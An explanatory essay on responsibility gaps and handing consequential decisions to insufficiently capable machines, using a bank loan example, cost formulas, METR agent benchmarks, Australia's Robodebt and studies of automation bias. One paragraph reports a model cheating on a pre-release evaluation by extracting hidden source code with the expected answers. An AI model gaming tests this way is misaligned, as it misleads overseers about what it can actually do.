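# Responsibility gaps: handing consequential decisions to machines that are not capable enough

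## Two worries: machines given too much authority, and harms nobody answers for

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies now let computer systems make many decisions that staff would otherwise make. This delegation includes cases where the machine acts alone and cases where a person approves its recommendation without checking it. When a delegated decision does harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no person or group fully meets the conditions for responsibility. The problem also arises in debates about companies, committees and governments, according to *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), an overview of the philosophical literature.

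Suppose a loan officer works at a bank that has bought a scoring system from a software firm. For each application, the system shows her a score and a recommendation to approve or decline. She has the authority to override it but has not done so in two years. A baker whose shop closed for six months after a flood applies for a loan to replace an oven. The system treats six months without sales as a sign of a failing business and recommends declining the loan, and she follows the recommendation. The baker would have repaid the loan in full, and by spring he has lost his lease.

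Two different things may have gone wrong when the system refused the baker a loan. The system may not be good enough to decide loan applications, or at least not those from businesses that have just had an unusual year. There may also be nobody who is responsible for the refusal. People tend to treat these as one complaint, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose the bank had tested the system for years against its best officers, and it made fewer mistakes than any of them. Delegating to it would then be reasonable, but it would still be wrong about some people. If the baker were one of them, and no one at the bank or the firm could have foreseen the error, he would have a grievance and nobody to bring it to. If anything, the system's competence would weaken his case, because the better its record, the less one can blame the people who relied on it.

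Suppose instead that the branch manager built the score himself in a spreadsheet over a weekend, ignored a colleague who showed him that it did little better than a coin toss, and ordered the staff to follow it. His fault is over-delegation, which means handing a machine more than it can reliably do, given the harm an error can do. But there is no responsibility gap, because everyone knows that he answers for the system.

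### Authority beyond competence

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to worry about machines' competence because of a program he wrote. ELIZA, which he described in 1966, held typed conversations. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest, and used a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. A remark containing "everybody" could produce a question about whom in particular the writer had in mind. The best-known script parodied a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA and how readily they treated it as a person. The tendency to credit a computer with understanding it lacks is still called the ELIZA effect.

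Ten years later Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book about what computers ought not to do. In the central passage, which Berry (2024) reproduces in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be "correct". He objects that computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. His argument rests on a contrast between calculation and judgment. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computation that someone could program, whereas choosing comes from judgment, which can take in emotion and other things that nobody can quantify.

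John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book and read it as an argument about competence, claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and said he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach. He held only that a machine would acquire its knowledge from a different kind of life, so its intelligence must stay alien to some range of human affairs. They disagreed most plainly over therapy. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine that treated patients if it cured them. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients of a machine would learn to regard themselves as objects.

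Weizenbaum makes two objections. The first is that machines lack wisdom, though the word "now" in his conclusion leaves open that this could change. The second is that some decisions wrong a person simply because a machine makes them, so a better machine would not remove the objection. This second objection is strongest for therapy, where the relation between two people is arguably part of the treatment. It is weaker for a loan, because the baker chiefly wants the right answer, though he might fairly object to a refusal on grounds that no officer would be willing to state to his face.

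In *The Singularity*, a short essay for the website Edge, the Tufts University philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) dismissed the fear of machines that outwit humanity as a distraction from a more immediate danger. He worried that people would gradually give up control to "artificial agents that can't think", through steps that each made sense locally. People already use calculators for long sums, no longer memorise train timetables, and have satellite navigators that keep track of where they are better than they can themselves. Dennett saw medical diagnosis as a later step in the same process. He did not object to delegation itself, and argued that if a system proves better than human experts at diagnosis, doctors are morally obliged to use its results and risk a malpractice suit if they defy it.

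Dennett attached two conditions. The first is that people must not delude themselves about what the machine understands. They are prone to do so (he cites ELIZA), and then they ask more of the machine than its designers intended and trust its results when they should not. The second is that people must keep up their own skills. The loan officer risks failing both conditions. After two years of signing, she may no longer be able to assess a file, even when she suspects the score is wrong. Dennett feared "basically clueless" machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

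Dennett thought that a "clueless" machine could still do a task well, which he called competence without comprehension. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) traces the idea to Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce a well-made organism although nothing in the process knows how to make one. Turing, who worked out the theory of the computer, showed that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2012 that before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that those jobs could be reduced to mechanical steps that required no understanding. Dennett told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not their source. This reverses the usual view of education, in which students go to university for comprehension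 and competence follows from it.

He conceded in the *Atlantic* article that the schoolroom view of competence is almost always right for human beings. This matters for delegation because people who are used to judging other people will easily read too much into a machine's record. An officer who judges ordinary loans well will probably cope with a flood, because her skill rests on knowing what a shop is and why a closed one earns nothing. A scoring system can match her on ordinary loans without offering the same assurance about the baker, because its record is evidence only about cases like those it contains.

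Dennett and Weizenbaum therefore disagree about a machine that is demonstrably better than the officer. Dennett thinks the bank should use it, and that an officer who overrides it on a hunch must justify doing so. Weizenbaum would first ask whether a machine should make that kind of decision at all. Dennett's version is more useful for most of the decisions that institutions now delegate, because one can test it by comparing the authority a machine has with what it can do. It also does not depend on how weak machines were in 2015, when he used IBM's Watson as his example of a promising diagnostician. "Clueless" is harder to defend as a description of machines today, but a far more capable system can still have authority beyond its competence if the people in charge have extended its authority faster than its competence grew.

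### Causing, owing, deserving blame

Weizenbaum (1972) had already connected the two worries in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He described the very large programs on which governments and armed forces had come to rely, including systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams wrote these programs over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the programmers had left and no one understood them any longer. Officials were making decisions by rules that nobody could state, and that nobody dared to change much for fear of breaking the system. Weizenbaum wrote that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, and that "responsibility has altogether evaporated".

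A few pages later, though, he insisted that the computer scientist is responsible for his actions and their consequences, like everyone else, and called it thoroughly immoral to use the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. This is compatible with his earlier statement that responsibility has evaporated only if "responsible" has more than one meaning. It has at least five that matter for the baker.

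In the thinnest sense, being responsible for something means having helped to cause it. The officer pressed the key, the bank put the score on her screen, and the firm decided what should count against an applicant, so all three helped to cause the refusal. Causing a harm isn't enough to deserve blame for it, since the flood also helped to cause the refusal and nobody blames a flood.

A duty attached to a role is different because it exists before anything goes wrong. The officer's job is to assess applications, and that presumably includes reading them. Her bank, as deployer (the organisation that uses the system), has to choose a suitable tool and give staff enough time to disagree with its output. The software firm, as developer, has to test the product and tell buyers where it fails. Weizenbaum, himself a computer scientist, cited a programming error that had destroyed 117 weather balloons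 at once in September 1971, and said that computer scientists must make the limitations of their systems "brilliantly clear".

A person is culpable for a harm if she deserves blame for it, which requires more than having caused it or held a particular role. On most accounts, she must meet a control condition, that she could affect what happened, and a knowledge condition, that she knew or should have known the relevant facts. Da Silva lists the opportunity to act otherwise as a further condition. This can count as part of control, so long as the opportunity is reasonable and not merely formal.

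The officer could have overridden the score. If the baker's letter about the flood was in the file and she had twenty minutes to read it, she should have known that the score was misleading, and she is culpable. Her habit of accepting the machine's output unchecked is common enough to have a name, automation bias, but that hardly excuses her. If the letter was not in the file, she fails the knowledge condition. If it was there but she had only three minutes per file and a manager who reprimanded anyone for an override, her control starts to look nominal.

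The bank had far more control than she did, since it bought the system and set the three minutes. Whether it is culpable depends mostly on what it knew or should have known. It should have known of the problem if flooded shopkeepers had sent it many complaints, but perhaps could not have known if it had run careful trials in a region without floods. The firm controlled the system's design but had no say in how the branch used it, and may never have learned that the bank was using a product for salaried borrowers to score bakeries. In the worst case, every party has a good excuse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn make such cases hard to avoid.

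Some doubt that the worst version occurs. According to Da Silva, Königs calls these gaps a "philosophical mirage", arguing that some developer's or user's recklessness or malice lies behind the harm. An officer who has not questioned a score in two years is an obvious candidate for recklessness. Much depends on how we interpret "should have known", because the more checking we demand of officers and banks, the fewer innocent parties there are.

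A gap can also exist when some people are partly at fault. Da Silva defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under the leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. In one of his examples, a ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts could identify no individual seriously enough at fault for a penalty that seemed to fit. The officer, likewise, may deserve a little blame for a loss much larger than her lapse. If the flood alone had ruined the baker, and everyone had taken reasonable precautions against it, there would be no gap, because no one could reasonably expect a culprit. But if an officer had refused him for the same bad reason without a machine, she would have been responsible. Himmelreich, another philosopher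 in Da Silva's survey, makes that comparison part of his definition of a gap.

The baker may want an explanation more than he wants a culprit. Being answerable for a decision means owing an explanation to the people it affects. This does not presuppose blame, since the bank owes him reasons even if the refusal was correct. The officer who meets him can truthfully say only that the system declined. The firm may know which inputs lowered the score, but it has no dealings with him. That leaves the bank, which can explain the refusal only if it has found out the reasons. Even then, the reasons would not settle who was at fault. Da Silva similarly argues that rules requiring AI systems to be explainable may improve the public's access to reasons without settling who is culpable.

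Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised, and it may exist without blame. A legislature could make banks compensate people for every wrongful automated refusal, however careful the banks had been, or let them recover the money from the software firm. But compensating the baker would not make anyone culpable who wasn't already, so Da Silva doubts that such schemes fill the gap, though they may be useful. Someone can also be to blame without being liable. The officer may have had the letter, the twenty minutes and every reason to look, and the law may still give the baker no claim against her, because she was free to refuse the loan.

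## When a machine is capable enough for a decision

Whether a machine is capable enough for a decision depends on the task, the conditions in which it will work, the consequences of an error and the alternative. An accuracy figure alone therefore cannot show whether the bank was wrong to let the scoring system decide. A system that errs on one application in twenty-five may be good enough for a £200 overdraft but far too error-prone for a loan on which a shop depends. It may also do much better with salaried borrowers than with bakeries. If the bank has so few officers that applicants would otherwise wait until summer, even a mediocre system may be the better choice.

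### Counting the cost of errors

Suppose an officer spends time worth k on each application and gets a share e_h of them wrong, and each error does harm worth c. On average an application then costs

k + e_h·c

A machine costs almost nothing to run, so if it gets a share e_m of applications wrong, each one costs

e_m·c

The bank can also have an officer review each output. If a review costs k_r and catches a share r of the machine's errors, the cost is

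k_r + e_m(1 − r)c

These formulas treat every error as equally serious, although refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one hurt different people by different amounts. The third formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct output.

In an invented example, the officer's time costs £50 per application, a review costs £10, and an error costs £10,000. The officer gets 2% of applications wrong and the machine 4%. Including errors, the average cost per application is £250 for the officer and £400 for the machine alone. With a reviewer who catches nine in ten of the machine's errors, the cost falls to £50, of which £40 comes from the errors that still get through. With a reviewer who catches three in ten, it is £290, and the bank would do better to let the officer decide. The machine with a reviewer costs less than the officer only if r, the share of errors the reviewer catches,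 is above 0.4.

The ranking changes with the stakes:

| Cost of an error | Officer | Machine alone | Machine, reviewer catches 90% | Machine, reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £70 | £40 | £14 | £38 |
| £10,000 | £250 | £400 | £50 | £290 |
| £100,000 | £2,050 | £4,000 | £410 | £2,810 |

The machine alone is a better choice than the officer when an error costs less than £2,500, which is her £50 divided by the two-point difference in error rates. Below that figure, her time costs more than the extra errors she avoids, so a less accurate machine can be good enough for small stakes. As the stakes rise, the cost of anyone's time matters less, and the better choice depends mainly on how many errors get through. The officer lets through 2%, while the reviewed machine lets through 4% multiplied by (1 − r), which is lower only if the reviewer catches more than half of the machine's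 errors. A bank that gives this machine its largest decisions is therefore relying on its reviewers, who may be hurried or too trusting.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the good reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the machine's correct outputs, and each of those mistakes also costs £10,000, the reviewed machine's average cost rises by £192 to £242, only slightly less than the officer's.

Whether the machine is capable enough also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Wrongly refusing a loan might cost the bank £1,000 in lost interest and the applicant £9,000. If the bank counts only its own loss, the machine alone is cheaper than the officer, at £40 against £70, and the bank will see that saving in its accounts. If it also counts the applicant's loss, the officer is cheaper.

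### Why error rates are hard to know

To use any of this, the bank has to know the machine's error rate, which it may never learn. It finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its records will never show that refusing the baker was a mistake.

An average error rate can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose the machine gets 40 of 1,000 applications wrong, the 4% in the example, and 12 of those errors are among the 20 applications from businesses that had to close for part of the year. Its error rate is 60% in that group and just under 3% everywhere else. At £10,000 an error, letting the machine decide costs an average of £6,000 for each application in the group. The bank should send those applications to an officer, but it will know to do so only if someone has looked at them separately.

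Similar problems arise with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or a code editor. The best-known measure of their ability is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

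METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, and warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A system that fails half the time is not reliable, and at 80% success the same model's horizon is about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The drop is steeper for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, with an uncertainty range of 27 minutes to almost three hours for the second figure.

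Even an 80% success rate is low for most decisions about people. On the numbers above, if a machine got one loan application in five wrong, a reviewer would have to catch 88% of its errors for the bank to do better than it did with the officer. METR publishes no horizon for 99% success. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So the measure is unavailable at about the level of reliability an institution would want before it let a machine act alone.

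A model with a 50% success rate can fail on the same tasks every time, rather than on half its attempts at each task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the first group in advance could safely hand over those tasks. Otherwise, the user might hand over tasks on which the model always fails, where retrying doesn't help.

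METR's time horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the method of estimating human times hardly affected how fast the horizons double, but did affect the horizons themselves. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as people ordinarily differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI systems than getting from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart is therefore better evidence that agents are improving than of how long a task one can hand over today.

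Some models also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it counted such attempts, so it is hard to know how well the model would do on a task with no hidden answer to find.

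METR's tasks are also more self-contained than ordinary work, and each has a clear criterion of success that a computer can check. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update to METR's tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

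*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported on the tasks that the company's own researchers give to agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A November update with the same title estimated how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours.

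That is fast progress, though Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates also differed widely between tasks. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when they monitored the training of a model, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A reviewer has no obvious place to start looking for these mistakes.

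Naam uses OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas estimates based on tests would be several hours. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Part of the difference arises because METR times professionals who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But the gaps he finds are 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, so unfamiliarity alone would not account for them.

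These figures all concern software and research and do not apply to loans or benefits. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. An institution that wants to know whether a system can handle its own cases has to test it on those cases, and keep testing as the system and the cases change.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with a system that used no machine learning. Centrelink, the agency that pays unemployment and other benefits, sets most of these payments by what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total from each employer, for the year or for the period of the job. Centrelink had long compared its records with the tax office's, and when they disagreed its staff could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, the government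 left it to recipients to explain the difference, often for jobs they had held years before. If they did not reply or could not produce evidence, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 has an annual income of A$26,000, which the system treats as A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while she was out of work, but she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

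Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't cancel out the error, because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Under a simplified rule, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to nothing in the fortnights when she worked and to A$500 in each of the others, or A$6,500 for the year. On an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to A$50 every fortnight, or A$1,300 for the year. The system would therefore calculate a debt of A$5,200, when in fact she owed nothing.

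Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their work is irregular, so the method was least accurate for many of those it was meant to check. The government saved the cost of the officer and left the recipients to do the review. How many errors were found then depended on whether people could find old payslips and understood that they needed to.

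In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It had announced a few days earlier that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. According to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement that added A$112 million to the refunds.

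A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but Cabinet approved the scheme without knowing this. When people appealed, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaged debts. The department did not challenge these rulings, which were not public, and kept raising debts the same way. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

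In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval, after the claimants' lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission.

The Robodebt computer calculated correctly throughout, but officials had given a simple calculation the authority to decide what people owed, and some of them had good reason to know that it could not decide this. Robodebt is therefore a clear case of over-delegation, closer to the branch manager with his spreadsheet than to a case in which every party has a good excuse.

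### Refusing a better machine

Keeping a person in charge can also do harm. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical formulas predict at least as well as trained clinicians in many tasks. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with experts on questions of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to almost half of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis.

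*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) made a similar comparison for bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, based largely on the risk that he will not return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict that risk, then simulated what would have happened if the city had followed it. The city could have reduced missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

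The researchers had the same problem that the bank had with refused applicants, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. They dealt with it partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handled similar cases. Their result is still a simulation, and it judges the model by a narrow goal. A judge may also care about a defendant's job or children, so a decision that looks like a poor prediction may be an attempt to weigh those things.

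Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported more recent evidence in *The Lancet Digital Health*, from a randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other, an AI system estimated each woman's risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The risk estimate generally determined whether one radiologist or two read the images. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. A hospital would probably miss some cancers if it rejected such a system on the grounds that a machine should not decide how closely a doctor looks.

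The formulas give the same result. If the bank's machine got 1% of applications wrong and its officer got 2% wrong, using the machine alone would be cheaper whatever an error cost. Over 10,000 applications, a bank that kept the officer out of caution would make 100 more mistakes. The applicants affected would have good reason to complain, but they would be unlikely to find out, because people rarely investigate an institution for keeping its existing procedures.

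This supports Dennett's view that people may have a duty to use a machine that is better than they are, but it does not show that a given machine is better in the conditions where it would be used. The Swedish trial tested software and radiologists together on the kind of patients the system was meant for, which is much stronger evidence than a high score on a set of old images.

### Reckoning and judgment

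A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people may still lack the judgment that certain decisions require. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that present systems are capable of reckoning but not of judgment. Reckoning is the skilled processing of representations, such as scores, images or sentences, without understanding what they are about. Judgment is deliberate thought committed to understanding the world correctly and acting well in the particular situation.

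The important part of judgment is commitment to the real thing that a record describes. Someone with judgment knows that the record may be wrong, and gives it up if it conflicts with the thing itself. Smith took up the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. In Smith's view, a system that doesn't care how things are cannot hold its own outputs to account, however good they are.

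In Robodebt, any official who looked into the case of the woman with 13 fortnights of work would have seen that the A$1,000 the system calculated was not her income in any of them. The system had no way to check that figure against her circumstances. The bank's score has the same defect, because it counts six months without sales but not a flood that caused them.

Smith thought reckoning systems extremely useful, and he did not claim that only humans could ever have judgment. He feared that people would rely on these systems for tasks that need judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect no more from one another. An officer who is allowed three minutes per file and may not override the score is already doing little more than reckoning.

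One can object that it makes no difference whether a system cares if its answers are right. A radiologist's concern for her patients is valuable because it makes her look harder, and if a machine finds more cancers without it, the patients have lost nothing. Smith could reply that concern for the truth matters most in situations nobody anticipated. But that is a reason to doubt a machine's accuracy in unusual cases, and better tests or better machines might remove that doubt. Models have also improved greatly since 2019, and many can now discuss a baker's flood sensibly. It is debatable whether that amounts to judgment in Smith's sense, because he was asking about the system's relation to the world as well as the quality of its answers.

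Others hold that some decisions need a human being, however accurate the machine is. Weizenbaum objected to machine therapists on these grounds. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make this argument about courts. In a democracy, they argue, those who judge should be subject to judgment too. A juror who convicts someone knows that she could be tried herself one day, whereas a machine could not be. On this view, a defendant convicted by a perfectly accurate machine would still have lost something, because no fellow citizen had taken on the burden of condemning him.

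In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that the law should recognise a general right to have a human decide. Human decisions are often biased, careless and hard to explain, so a right to one may be worth little to the person who invokes it. He suggests that people would often do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system its designers have tested and corrected to an adequate standard.

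The argument from role reversal is strongest for decisions that condemn someone, such as criminal verdicts, because they express a community's blame as well as settling a fact. It has much less force for breast screening, where hardly anyone would accept a worse chance of finding a tumour to have a human reader. A loan decision is closer to screening, and the bank could let an officer hear the baker out and still use the best machine available. If one applicant in twenty asked for a hearing, and each hearing cost £50 of an officer's time, hearings would add £2.50 to the average cost of an application.

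## Why people hand over more than the machine can do

The branch manager ordered his staff to follow a spreadsheet even though he had seen evidence that it barely beat a coin toss. Most over-delegation happens without that kind of stubbornness. A loan officer who signs whatever the system recommends may sincerely believe that she is checking it, and her bank may save money by letting her continue. Over-delegation has several causes, and a bank that fixed one would still have the others. They are inattention, the way an institution describes its machines, people's wish to avoid doing something shabby themselves, and the fact that someone else often bears the consequences of the errors.

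### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the officer refuses the baker a loan even though his letter about the flood is in the file. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the officer relies on the system to mark suspicious applications and it passes one with forged accounts, she may approve the loan without opening the accounts. Complacency is the related habit of watching a machine less closely because it usually works.

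Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency appears when people have to divide their attention between the automated task and other tasks. Experts were prone to it as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. On this account, the officer's lapse comes from how she divides her attention more than from laziness. With three minutes per file, she looks where she expects to find problems, and a machine that is right 24 times in 25 gives her little reason to look for them in its output.

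*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the system, making the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, but still dropped from 82% to 46%.

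Part of that drop may be the loss of good advice, because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy well below baseline. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than specialists do. People also defer more when an output is hard to check independently. Explanations from the system do not reliably help, and they occasionally increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

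Language models could make the problem worse, because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested automation bias in a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the model. Those given advice containing errors diagnosed less accurately than those given error-free advice. These safeguards evidently did not fully protect them, as Parasuraman and Manzey would have predicted. But because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, the trial measures the effect of errors in the advice and cannot show whether doctors would do better without the model.

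Whether automation bias leaves patients worse off depends on how often the model is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is far worse than a hospital should accept from a real product. The Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without, though its radiologists were presumably no less prone to automation bias than anyone else. A tool can therefore mislead people on the cases it gets wrong and still leave patients better off overall. But it is dangerous for an institution to count on reviewers to catch the remaining errors, because reviewers are weakest on those cases.

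### Calling the machine an employee

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which processes a finance department's invoices and gets monthly performance reviews, although a human manager must still approve each payment. Emma Wiles, of Boston University, and her co-authors at Boston Consulting Group's research institute wanted to know whether managers check the same work less carefully when they think of the agent that produced it as an employee.

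The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts. About a week later, 857 of them completed an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third read that they came from a human employee called Alex. All three groups received the same documents.

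The researchers scored each manager's accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of planted errors the manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Managers could also ask for a further review, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most. Finally, they divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

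The table gives the results for the "AI tool" label and the change when the label was "AI employee".

| Outcome | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers with agents on the chart, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.48 | almost none | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | almost none | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a further review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
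| Accountability given to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across the whole sample, none of the average effects on the main outcomes was statistically significant. The study's well-known effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already included AI agents on their org charts. In that group, the accuracy score fell by 16% and requests for further review rose by 44%.

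Press accounts often leave this out. Fortune (2026) reported the drop in errors found and the shift of blame as though they applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by the firm's researchers, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors and does not mention the subgroup. That figure probably describes the same subgroup, where the share of errors caught fell 7 points from 37%, a drop of about 19%. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* separates the subgroup from the rest but calls the 16% a reduction in "monitoring intensity". The experiment measured how accurately managers reviewed, and a manager can monitor closely and still miss errors.

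The subgroup results also need caution. If managers from these organisations returned for the experiment at the same rate as the others, there were about 190 of them, or just over 60 for each label. The evidence that they differed from other managers is fairly strong for accuracy and requests for review, but weaker for accountability. The researchers also could not randomly assign managers to companies with AI agents on their charts. Such companies tend to be larger, and the managers in them who took part were more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and use of AI did not explain the pattern, but a difference they did not measure still could.

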